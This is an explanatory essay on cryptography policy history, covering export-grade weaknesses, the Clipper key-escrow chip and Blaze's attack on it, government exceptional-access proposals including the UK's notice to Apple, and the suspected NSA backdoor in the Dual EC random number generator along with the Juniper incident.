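| DROWN, 26 March 2016 | 15% | 16% | 28% |

Email was often worse protected than the web. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that Logjam affected 14.8% of the servers that pass encrypted email to one another.

The steep fall in FREAK's first week probably happened because a few companies that host content for many sites, such as Akamai, switched off the export methods. Most of the vulnerable sites in the top million did nothing that week. All these figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not victims. A FREAK attack also needed a vulnerable browser. About 18% of visits to the researchers' test page came from vulnerable browsers, but the visitors were not a random sample.

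The export rules were only part of the cause. The government had relaxed them fifteen years earlier, and a 2006 revision of TLS had dropped the export methods. Programmers kept the old code, and server operators left it switched on so that old browsers could still connect. But without the rules, nobody would have had a reason to design a 512-bit option. The limit also failed to account for keys becoming easier to break over time. Adrian and colleagues write that the export keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but by 2015 anyone with $100 could break one.

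### Did the controls work?

Senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread abroad and weaken their ability to intercept communications, but they defended export controls as a way to delay this. Supporters of the controls pointed out that few businesses abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted.

Critics replied that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. By March 1996, the security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 American and foreign encryption products, and it judged the foreign ones about as good as the American ones. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, notes that foreign firms could build their own versions of DES because the United States had published the design.

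The National Research Council committee was less impressed by the foreign products. It read brochures and manuals for a sample of them and found a British program that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one with a "super-password" known to the vendor. Most customers wanted encryption built into a word processor or browser, which few foreign firms offered. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. The NSA had an interest in that finding, but the committee also concluded that foreign firms had not yet filled the gap. American firms made over half the world's information technology sales, so restricting their products slowed the use of encryption abroad.

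It is harder to say how much the controls reduced the use of encryption abroad. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy as much as they wanted, which suggests that lack of interest explained much of the low use abroad. But the comparison is imperfect because the controls had also weakened products sold in the United States.

The evidence on lost sales is weak too. Software firms said the controls were causing them to lose the market to foreign rivals, but if those rivals had few competing products in 1996, they can't have taken many sales by then. Rivals' sales figures would not include customers who gave up on strong encryption, or who never asked for it because they expected a long wait for a licence. Estimates of the market at stake ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to the value of every product that might include encryption, which is too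 wide a range to test anyone's claim.

The U.S. Department of Commerce defended the controls after 1996 by saying they achieved their purpose of denying exports that would harm national security. That defence is close to circular, since any refused licence would count as a success even if the customer bought the same thing elsewhere. A better test is whether the controls kept strong encryption from the people the NSA most wanted to overhear. The major powers still had it because they made their own ciphers, and a determined smaller group could download PGP. The controls worked best against people who would have used strong encryption if it had come with their software, but would not go looking for it. Some of these people were probably useful intelligence targets, but many were ordinary customers of American firms, including Americans who had downloaded the weaker export version of Netscape.

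## The Clipper chip and later demands for access to encrypted data

Export controls did not stop American firms from selling strong encryption to Americans, and in 1992 AT&T announced that it would do so. Its TSD-3600D was a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the conversation with DES. If both callers had one, nobody could listen in, including police with a court order. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried about criminals using the device and that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative.

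The alternative was key escrow, in which third parties hold copies of decryption keys for release to the state. In April 1993 the White House proposed a standard built around an escrow chip called Clipper. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip instead of DES and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES version, though no law required it to, and its customers could no longer buy an encrypted telephone to which the government had no key.

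### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than the DES key, so the machine that broke DES in 1998 would have needed more than 400,000 years to try every Skipjack key. The government let only a small panel of outside experts examine the cipher. It also restricted Skipjack to tamper-resistant chips from approved suppliers, so programmers could not write their own versions.

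Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own 80-bit secret, the unit key. Two federal agencies, NIST and a branch of the Treasury, were each to hold one share of this key. Investigators had to XOR the two shares to get the unit key, so one share alone gave no information about it. If the shares had been the first and last 40 bits of the key, a dishonest official with one share could have found the rest in at most 2^40 attempts. A student completed a search of that size on a single computer in 1996.

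For each call, the two devices agreed on a new session key. The caller's chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, lists its three parts:

| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells investigators which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets them decrypt the call |
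| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check the field |

The chip encrypted the whole field with a family key, which was the same in every Clipper chip. To listen to a call, investigators would go through these steps:

1. They record the encrypted call and its access field.
2. They decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number.
3. They send the serial number and proof of legal authority to the two agencies, and each returns its share of the unit key.
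4. They XOR the shares, and use the resulting unit key to decrypt the session key.
5. They decrypt the call with the session key.

After the fourth step, the investigators can decrypt any call they record from that chip, including calls outside the dates on the court order.

Government access fails if the caller leaves out the access field, so the engineers designed the receiving chip not to decrypt anything until it had received a valid field for the current session key.

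### Blaze's attack

After NSA staff came to Bell Laboratories to explain Clipper, Blaze and a colleague posted a factual summary online. The agency then invited Blaze to its headquarters, gave him samples of a computer card with a more advanced escrow chip to test, and agreed that he could publish what he found. He decided to investigate how the chip forced people to send the access field.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. It could only test the checksum, a short number calculated from the session key, the rest of the field and a value that changed with each message. The checksum blocked the obvious attacks. Blaze's card rejected a field from an earlier session and any field in which he had changed a single one of the 128 bits.

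But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. If someone makes up a random 128-bit string, the receiving chip decrypts it with the family key and gets random bits where the checksum should be, which have a one in 65,536 chance of being right. A cheat can therefore test random strings privately on the chip in their own device until one passes, which takes 65,536 attempts on average.

When a sender transmits the false field, the recipient's chip accepts it and decrypts the message normally. Investigators who decrypt the field find a correct checksum, but the serial number and session key are random bits. The sender gets the full strength of Skipjack, and investigators can't use the escrowed keys to read the message. The recipient needs no special equipment.

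Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's card, so 65,536 attempts would take about 42 minutes, and a user would have to repeat the search for each new session key. Few people would wait that long to make a telephone call, but they might to send an email or a large file. Using several chips in parallel would shorten the wait.

If two people both wanted to avoid escrow, the recipient's chip could generate a valid field for the shared session key and feed it back to itself, so they did not have to search for one and the sender did not have to transmit one. In one common mode of encryption, this scrambled only the first block of the message, which the sender could make a dummy block.

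The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. Some AT&T executives did not understand why an employee would publish a flaw in the company's own product, but the managers at Bell Laboratories supported him. NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that police could still wiretap with legal authority.

NIST had a point, because the attack did not break Skipjack or expose an honest user's calls. A 32-bit checksum would also have helped, because the search would then have taken about five years on Blaze's card. But the NSA had designed the access field in secret, and an outsider found the weakness using only the chip's ordinary functions. More public review before the chip went into production would probably have caught the weakness.

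### Why few people bought it

When NIST asked for comments on the escrow standard, nearly all the written replies opposed it. The National Research Council records that NIST adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, for voluntary use. Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had said it could read, and who would protect the database of keys. Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, called Clipper "an unworkable proposal thrown together much too rapidly".

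Industry was friendlier at first. Products with escrow could be exported freely, and Foley notes that companies agreed to make or sell them. Few customers bought them, although in 1995 the military ordered 750,000 cards containing the more advanced chip. AT&T was the only company that made a full product using the system. Heninger's *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors* dates the abandonment of Clipper to 1996.

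Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery. Computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt with ordinary software at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip. Officials tried to revive escrow under the name "key recovery", and in 1995 they proposed making it easier to export programs with keys of up to 64 bits if someone held a copy of the keys for the government. They gave up by the end of the decade.

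The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but the attack did not extend to the full cipher. The agency had apparently offered the public a sound cipher, but customers could not check this while the design was secret.

### The case for access

Officials who want exceptional access, meaning any built-in way for the state to read encrypted data, base their case on powers that courts already grant. A judge can authorise the police to search a house or listen to a telephone line. But if a suspect's messages are encrypted and only the suspect's phone holds the key, the police cannot read them even with a valid order. American officials call this "going dark". They also argue that the companies chose these designs and could choose others. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told the Senate in 2015 that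 the difficulty was "a business model question" rather than a technical one.

Comey was partly right, since many email and storage companies hold their customers' keys and millions of people accept this. The number of investigations that encryption has stopped is harder to establish. According to official wiretap statistics that Blaze cites, American police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often get messages from the sender's computer before encryption or from the recipient's after decryption.

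I wouldn't rely much on that figure today. Large messaging services did not yet encrypt everything by default then, and the statistics leave out wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear nothing.

### The cryptographers' reply

Eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, Diffie and Ross Anderson, answered the officials in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They began by arguing that customers did not need everything the government wanted. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee loses the original, but nobody needs one for a telephone call, because the callers can ring each other again. The government wanted keys for calls too, and it wanted to be able to obtain keys without the user's knowledge, within two hours of a request, at any time of day.

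Escrowed keys are harder to protect than a company's own spare key. A company can lock its spare key in a safe and open it once a year, but an escrow agent has to keep its keys ready for use and handle requests, any of which could be forged, from thousands of police forces. Agents would hold the keys of millions of users, so one corrupt employee could do a great deal of harm. The group did not claim that escrow was mathematically impossible, and Heninger likewise describes it as provably secure in theory but difficult to secure in practice.

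Most of the same people, joined by several new colleagues, wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). By then, many programs deleted each session key after use, so that someone who broke into a computer could not decrypt earlier messages. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that exceptional access would require someone to keep those keys or a master key that could recover them. It would also add complexity to programs that already had too many flaws, and create stores of keys that foreign intelligence services would want to steal. A company that opened messages for the United States would also struggle to refuse the same demand from China.

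An access key would be harder to protect than the keys technology companies use to sign software updates, which supporters of access can cite as evidence that companies already protect some very valuable secrets. A company signs updates fairly rarely and can limit the process to a few employees, but it would have to use an access key every time a court approved a request.

Christopher Wray, Comey's successor at the FBI, suggested in 2018 that a country able to put a man on the moon could build secure access. Blaze had already mocked that comparison, saying it was like claiming that such a country could surely put a man on the sun. People accept many imperfect systems, so the joke goes too far if it means that no form of access can ever be safe enough. But the officials wanted a system that served every police force and kept out every foreign spy, and they had not produced a design that cryptographers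 could test.

### GCHQ's silent participant

In November 2018, two GCHQ officials suggested in an essay for the website Lawfare that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's group chat or call. They were Ian Levy, who had defended keeping the agency's two missions together, and Crispin Robinson, its technical director for cryptanalysis.

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants' devices hold the keys to the messages. But the company usually runs the directory that each phone uses to look up the other devices in the chat. If the company adds an investigator's device to the directory, a suspect's phone will send that device a copy of each message that it can decrypt. The encryption still works normally, and nobody keeps a database of keys. The company has to act against each target separately, which makes mass surveillance harder than it would be with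 a master key.

But the company would have to hide the new participant. Messaging apps tell users when someone joins a chat, and many let them compare codes to check that no stranger's device has been added. AT&T's original telephone had a similar check, a four-character code that both callers could read aloud. GCHQ's proposal would require the app to give its users false information. In 2019, Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp joined dozens of organisations and experts in an open letter against the idea. They argued that users could no longer trust these checks, and that the hidden feature could be abused or have flaws. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

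The two sides disagree about whether users should have to trust the company. Levy and Robinson relied on the company to add an investigator only when the law allowed it. End-to-end encryption is meant to protect users even if the company is dishonest, hacked or under pressure from a government. A feature for adding hidden participants removes that protection for everyone using the app, although investigators would use it against only a few.

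### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

American telephone companies have had to build in access for the police since Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in 1994. Thirty years later, hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several of those companies. The US government attributes the intrusions to China, which denies responsibility. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have had access to the systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

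The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed part of this on 13 November 2024, saying the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that American police and agencies had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

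The two agencies did not say in their statement that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. Telephone companies keep call records for billing, and unencrypted calls pass through their networks whether or not the police have access. The hackers might therefore have stolen much of the same material even if Congress had never passed the wiretap law. Salt Typhoon is good evidence that companies failed to protect information gathered for the state, but weaker evidence that the law caused the break-ins.

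A Greek case fits the cryptographers' warning better. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges for lawful interception. They tapped the phones of about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

Neither case involved stored encryption keys, so neither directly tests escrow. But in December 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of encryption the FBI had complained about for a decade.

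### Britain's order to Apple

A month later Britain ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. The Home Office used a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to change its services so that it can help investigators. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reports that the first notice dates from January 2025 and covered the backups of American and British citizens.

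The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service. Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' backups and photos in its data centres, and can decrypt this data if it receives a warrant. With the feature on, only the customer's devices hold those keys, so neither Apple nor someone who breaks into its servers can read the data.

Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, to new British users on 21 February 2025 but kept it available everywhere else, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain*. Apple said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. Fifteen types of iCloud data remained end-to-end encrypted by default in Britain, but backups and photos did not.

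American politicians objected strongly to a British order that reached American data. Donald Trump compared it to something you hear about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. Britain dropped this first order after months of talks. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that a second order covered only "British users". The campaign group, which is also suing the government, points out that outsiders do not know whether this means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

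The tribunal that hears such cases dismissed Apple's first challenge that month because circumstances had changed. Apple still could not offer the feature in Britain, and it filed a new complaint in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

Until November 2026 the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed, telling the tribunal that confirmation would help hostile actors. The judges rejected this on 19 November and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press, and it had also allowed Apple to brief American officials (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). Levy and Robinson had expected the details of any access scheme to become public anyway (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government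 served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They had also argued that criminals would not simply change services when they found out.

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This is a fair description for customers who never turned the feature on, but Apple had deliberately given up that ability for those who did, and would have to redesign the feature to regain it.

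The British police probably gained something from Apple's withdrawal, since a suspect who might have turned the feature on now has backups that Apple can decrypt. But a careful suspect can avoid iCloud or encrypt files with another program. Law-abiding British customers have lost a defence against thieves and foreign spies that Apple still offers customers elsewhere. The government has not published figures that would let outsiders compare the gain with the loss.

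Clipper's critics could read the proposal, comment on it and refuse to buy the telephone, whereas the law barred Apple from discussing the notice with its customers. The notice's contents are still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that existing British users will eventually have to turn the feature off to keep their iCloud accounts, though Apple had set no deadline by late November. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal expects to hear the case on whether the notice is lawful, including Apple's argument that the 2016 Act does not let the government regulate the security features a company offers.

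## Dual EC: a standard with a suspected NSA backdoor

In June 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC, to which the NSA may have secretly held a key. The NSA designed the generator and supplied its two constants, P and Q, and a hidden relation between them could serve as the key. Buyers of Clipper telephones, by contrast, could know that the government would hold a key.

Programs use random number generators to make both secret keys and values that they send unencrypted, such as the random string in a web server's first message to a browser. An eavesdropper can read the unencrypted values, so a generator is safe only if nobody can use them to work out the secret keys.

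### The rule and its secret number

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point P gives the point *s*P. A computer can do this quickly even if *s* has 256 bits, but nobody has found a practical way to calculate *s* from P and *s*P.

Dual EC uses a standard curve called P-256 and two fixed points on it, P and Q. It keeps a secret 256-bit number *s*, its state. Each step uses the state to make an output *r* and a new state *s*′, where x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point:

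*r* = x(*s*Q), without its top 16 bits

*s*′ = x(*s*P)

Someone who sees *r* can't work back to *s*, and without *s* they can't calculate *s*P.

The exception is a person who knows the number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Such a number always exists on this curve. Outsiders can't find it, but whoever sets the constants can pick *d* first and calculate one point from the other. Multiplying the output point by *d* then gives:

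*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The x-coordinate of *s*P is the new state. With it, the attacker can run the generator forward exactly as the victim's computer does, but cannot run it backward to recover earlier outputs.

The same trick works with powers of small numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let *h* = 5 stand in for Q, and let *d* = 3. The stand-in for P is then *g* = 10, the remainder of 5^3 = 125. Each output is *h*^*s* and each new state is *g*^*s*.

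| State *s* | Output 5^*s* | New state 10^*s* | Output cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

If the state is 7, then 5^7 = 78,125 leaves a remainder of 17, which is the output, and 10^7 leaves 14, which is the new state. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can cube 17 to get 4,913, which also leaves 14. From that one output, they now have the generator's state and can calculate the next two outputs, 13 and 18, before the generator produces them.

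With numbers this small, anyone could find *d* by trying a few powers. P-256 has about 2^256 points, and even the fastest known methods would take far too long to find *d*.

Unlike a short DES key, which anyone who can afford enough chips can break, *d* helps only the people who have it. This would suit an agency with the NSA's two missions. The NSA calls such a weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

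### Why dropping 16 bits barely helps

The generator removes the top 16 bits of each x-coordinate and releases the other 240, so the attacker has to guess the missing bits. There are only 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities, the same number that made Clipper's checksum too weak. About half of them match no point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. Each candidate matches two points, but both lead to the same new state, so the attacker needs to try only one.

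The attacker multiplies each candidate by *d*, calculates the next output and compares it with the generator's actual output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues ran this search in about 3.7 seconds on a single processor core, using constants for which they had chosen *d* themselves (*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, 2014).

If the generator had released only half of every x-coordinate, an attacker who knew *d* would have faced about 2^127 candidates.

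### How the NSA's generator became a standard

A banking standards committee began work on random number generators in about 1998. John Kelsey of NIST, who joined in 2003, recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that NIST and NSA staff did most of the work, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. He also said that P and Q came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA", according to Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014), a page on a website that collects research on the generator. The NIST standard listed only Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker as authors.

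Kelsey did not feel able to judge the mathematics. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes two notes from his draft. In one, he asked "one of the NSA guys" to check his section on Dual EC, and in the other he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here". In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key".

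Anyone with that private key could calculate *d*. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q more openly, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. One such method is to run a published string through a hash function, which scrambles it into a fixed-length number, and use the result as Q's x-coordinate. Nobody would then know how Q relates to P. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

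Other people did understand that Dual EC could contain a backdoor. In January 2005 two employees of Certicom, a Canadian encryption firm, applied for a patent on using Dual EC for key escrow and on ways to prevent such use. The application became public in July 2006, but the firm did not draw attention to it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also raised the problem with the banking committee in 2005. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.

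NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, then advised them not to. It also refused to certify Dual EC with any points but the NSA's. A firm that wanted its use of Dual EC certified therefore had to accept constants it could not check.

The generator also became part of an international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draft that did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included it. ISO issued a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

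Researchers found a different problem before NIST had finished the standard. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. The practical effect was modest, but the bias weakened the case for Dual EC, which was about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the standard. Its supporters had justified the slowness by saying that it offered more mathematical assurance. The obvious remedy was to release far fewer bits at each step. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this would also have closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard in June without making the change.

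Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow made the backdoor widely known at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they objected that the standard did not say where Q came from and showed how to use the number connecting it to P. They added that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Bruce Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* repeated the warning in Wired that November.

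NIST wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have", the secret numbers. That was a poor reason to keep the constants, because a person who had *d* would leave no evidence of it. NIST could have removed the doubt by recommending a new Q made from a published string. Instead, it approved 73 products with Dual EC between 2008 and 2013, by Bernstein's count. Kelsey later acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that there had been many reasons to reject or modify the generator, but "we left it in."

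### The 2013 reports and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports described the agency's SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, which had a budget of $275.4 million in fiscal year 2012. The project worked with American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage their commercial products' designs" so that the NSA could exploit the products. One of its aims was to influence standards for commercial public-key encryption. A budget document reads: "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact."

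In its first article, The New York Times wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in a 2006 standard. The article, which did not name Dual EC, also reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". NIST responded by advising against Dual EC and later removed the generator from its standard.

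Dual EC was the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to other companies to build into their products, though most cryptographers had by then assumed that nobody used it. RSA made it the default in 2004, according to Heninger. On 19 September 2013, RSA told developers to stop using the default, as Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied that it had entered into a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed, but it did not deny taking money from the agency. Its chairman, Art Coviello, told the company's conference in February 2014 that RSA's encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers. He said that using Dual EC as the default "allowed us to meet government certification requirements".

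That explains why RSA would offer Dual EC, but not why RSA would make it the default. The standard contained three other generators, all much faster, and in 2004 NIST had not yet approved any of the four. A payment would explain the choice better, but it would not show that RSA knew about the backdoor, since the public warning came three years later and the company may have trusted the agency's advice.

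### Attacks on web software

The basic attack needs almost a whole block of output, and web connections may not reveal that much. Checkoway and colleagues tested whether the attack would work on real programs that use TLS. They did not know the NSA's *d*, so they replaced the standard constants with their own and attacked the modified programs. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

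| Software | Missing bits to guess | Longest attack time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 | 64 minutes |
| Windows, using an earlier connection | 32 | 63 minutes |
| Windows, using a single connection | about 34 | 3 hours |

A TLS server sends 28 random bytes in its first message, two fewer than Dual EC outputs in one block. The Java version of BSAFE revealed only those 28 bytes, so an attacker had to guess the two missing bytes as well as the two that the generator drops. The C version also sent an unencrypted session ID generated with Dual EC, which gave the attacker a complete block.

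An eavesdropper could record a connection and decrypt it years later. With some kinds of signature, breaking one connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the server.

OpenSSL, a widely used free library, had a certified version of Dual EC that shut down as soon as anyone switched it on, so probably nobody had ever used it. The researchers repaired a copy and broke it. The attack took from about a second to 83 minutes or more, depending on how much they assumed the attacker knew about extra input that OpenSSL mixed into the generator's state.

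It's unclear how many people the weakness exposed. Windows used Dual EC only if someone selected it. A scan of 8 million web servers found 386 with the identifying mark of BSAFE for Java, but it could not count servers using the C version in the same way.

Two further changes would have helped an attacker. One was a March 2007 revision of the standard. In the 2006 version, a program could mix extra input, such as the time, into *s* before each request. This often defeated the attack, because the attacker could calculate x(*s*P) but did not know *s*. The revision added another update at the end of each request, so the extra input went into x(*s*P) instead, and an attacker who could guess the input could continue the attack. The official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that without helping the attacker,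 but according to Project Bullrun, it is unclear whether anyone made the change for the sake of the backdoor.

The other was Extended Random, an addition to TLS that an NSA employee and an outside consultant proposed in 2008 at the Defense Department's request. It made each side send a longer random value in the clear. The proposal included little justification for this, and the 28 random bytes TLS already used made repetition negligibly likely. The longer value would have cut the work of attacking BSAFE for Java by a factor of 65,536 for someone who knew *d*. Extended Random never became a standard. RSA wrote code for it, but the code was switched off in the versions the researchers tested.

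Richard George, the former NSA official who had defended the agency's work on DES, told a conference in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and show that they could recover the data in real life. "No one has done it yet," he said, although the researchers had posted their results the month before.

### Someone changes the lock at Juniper

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which companies and the US government used to encrypt links between their offices. In October 2008, a year after the public warning, Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. As precautions, it used its own Q instead of the NSA's and put the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the raw values that an attacker needs.

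The second generator never ran. In a 2016 analysis, retold in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Stephen Checkoway and a largely different team found that two parts of the program shared a counter. The part that supplied fresh Dual EC output set the counter to 32, and the loop that ran the second generator stopped once the counter passed 31. The program therefore skipped the loop and output the Dual EC values still in its memory. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed this.

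The same release lengthened the firewall's unencrypted random values from 20 bytes, too few for the attack, to 32, enough to include a whole block of the generator's output. The firewall also began generating these values in advance, usually before the secret keys, so an attacker could often read one and predict the key for that same connection.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder had to change little else besides the expected answer in a self-test. Juniper shipped the altered code for about three years, and anyone who knew the matching *d* could decrypt traffic from the affected firewalls. The generator's output still looked random, so testing it could not have revealed the switch. Hidden behaviour in AI models poses a similar problem for testers.

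After the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers in October 2013 that ScreenOS was safe because it used the company's own constants and a second generator. Neither was true by then. Juniper found the unauthorised code in 2015 and announced it that December, but its first patch only restored the old Q. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC after the press covered the researchers' findings.

The team confirmed that the attack worked on a NetScreen device they had bought. They installed their own Q, set up three kinds of encrypted connection and decrypted each one from its recorded traffic alone.

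Juniper has not explained how it chose its original Q or why it adopted Dual EC. As far as the researchers could tell, its own engineers made the 2008 changes. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had replaced Q. It cited an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

Juniper's intruder took over a weakness already in the product by replacing one constant. This didn't require stealing any keys, which was the risk that critics of key escrow had mostly warned about. A secret meant for "nobody but us" protects users only while nobody else can change the constant it depends on.

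### Did the NSA hold the key?

The mathematics proves that a backdoor was possible, and the tests show that someone with *d* could have used it against real products. Juniper has admitted that somebody altered its code. But nobody has published the *d* for the NSA's constants, or any traffic decrypted with it. Heninger writes that there is "still no way to prove" that the NSA put a backdoor in the standard.

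The case against the NSA is circumstantial but strong. The agency supplied the constants and blocked discussion of a safer way to make them. It helped get a slow, biased generator into standards and, according to Reuters, paid a company to use it. Its own documents describe a programme for such activities. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that there was "strong reason to believe" that the NSA knew how P and Q were related. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, Green observes that almost any single fact in such a case has an innocent explanation, so investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences.

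George has offered the innocent explanation that the NSA wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and was happy for other people to use different constants. This fits the agency's request to certify existing devices but not the reported payment to RSA, and it doesn't explain why Johnson was forbidden to discuss an open way to generate Q.

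In another case, suspicion of the NSA's constants was wrong. The agency supplied unexplained seed numbers for the standard elliptic curves, including P-256, which Dual EC uses. For years some people feared that it had picked the seeds to produce weak curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI model had found where the seeds came from, and *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reproduced the result. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time of day. Even someone free to pick any moment in 1997 or 1998 would have had barely 30 bits of choice, too few to target a small class of weak curves or hide a backdoor.

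A similar search could show how Q was generated only if the NSA had used an equally predictable method. If the agency instead picked a properly random number, calculated Q from it and destroyed the number, it cannot prove that now. If it had generated Q in 2004 by hashing a published string, others could have checked Q's origin without relying on the agency's word.

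## Trust in American standards after 2013

The Snowden reports gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American technology and cryptographers a reason to doubt any standard the NSA had helped develop. NIST regained the trust of most cryptographers within a few years. But cryptographers had also doubted sound work, including elliptic curves that turned out to have an innocent origin.

### Lost sales

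In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. The lower figure assumed that they would eventually lose about 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher figure 20%. Castro relied mainly on a survey that summer by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. About 10% of the foreign respondents had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one.

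James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion. He also counted the American customers who might leave and the business that foreign providers might lose because their own governments spied too. In 2015, Forrester cut its estimate to $47 billion.

These figures depend mostly on their assumptions. The alliance surveyed its own members within weeks of the first reports, and people who say they are less likely to buy something often buy it anyway. A customer who cancelled one American contract may have signed another. Some losses were real. In June 2014, the German government said it would end its contract with Verizon because of the spying revelations, but one contract is little help in estimating the total.

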